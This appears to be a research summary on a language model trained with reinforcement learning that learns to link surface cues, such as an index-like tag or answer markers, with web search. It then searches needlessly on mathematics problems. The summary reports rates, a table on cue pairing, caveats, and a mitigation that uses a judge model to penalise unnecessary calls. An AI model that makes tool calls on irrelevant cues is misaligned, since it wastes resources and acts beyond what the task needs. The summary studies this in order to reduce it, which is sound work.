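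The researchers added a cue to every factual question, then tested whether adding the same cue to a mathematics problem would make the model search the web. One cue, a tag that looked like a reference to a web index, raised the share of grade-school problems on which the model searched from 0.9% to 40.1%. Another, an instruction to put the final answer between two markers, raised the share on harder problems from 1.7% to 23.4%.

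They also varied how strongly the second cue was tied to factual questions. The table gives the percentage-point increase in searches when the cue appears.

| Share of training examples with the cue that were factual questions | Harder problems | Grade-school problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

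Breaking the pairing stopped the needless searching. At 50%, the remaining increases are about the same size as those in a model trained without any cue, 1.5 and 1.8 points. The effect had already disappeared at 70%, so complete balance was not necessary. But each row comes from a single training run and the test covered only one cue, so the sharp drop between 80% and 70% may not occur in other runs or with other cues.

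Cues tied to the mathematics problems had little effect. For example, a tag suggesting program code did not make the model run much more Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that a cue affects tool use only if the model is learning to use the tool well. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions but hardly changed on the mathematics. The meaning of the cue also seems to matter, since code-like tags on factual questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The role of skill remains a hypothesis, because the model had only two tools and learned to use only one of them well.

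The researchers also reduced the extra searches without breaking the pairing. They used another language model to judge whether each tool call was necessary, and for each unnecessary call they subtracted half the reward for a correct answer. This reduced the extra searches to 0.3 points or less for all three search-related cues, without lowering overall accuracy. Unlike breaking the pairing, this method doesn't require knowing what the cue is, because the judge only has to identify unnecessary calls, such as a web search for a mathematics problem.
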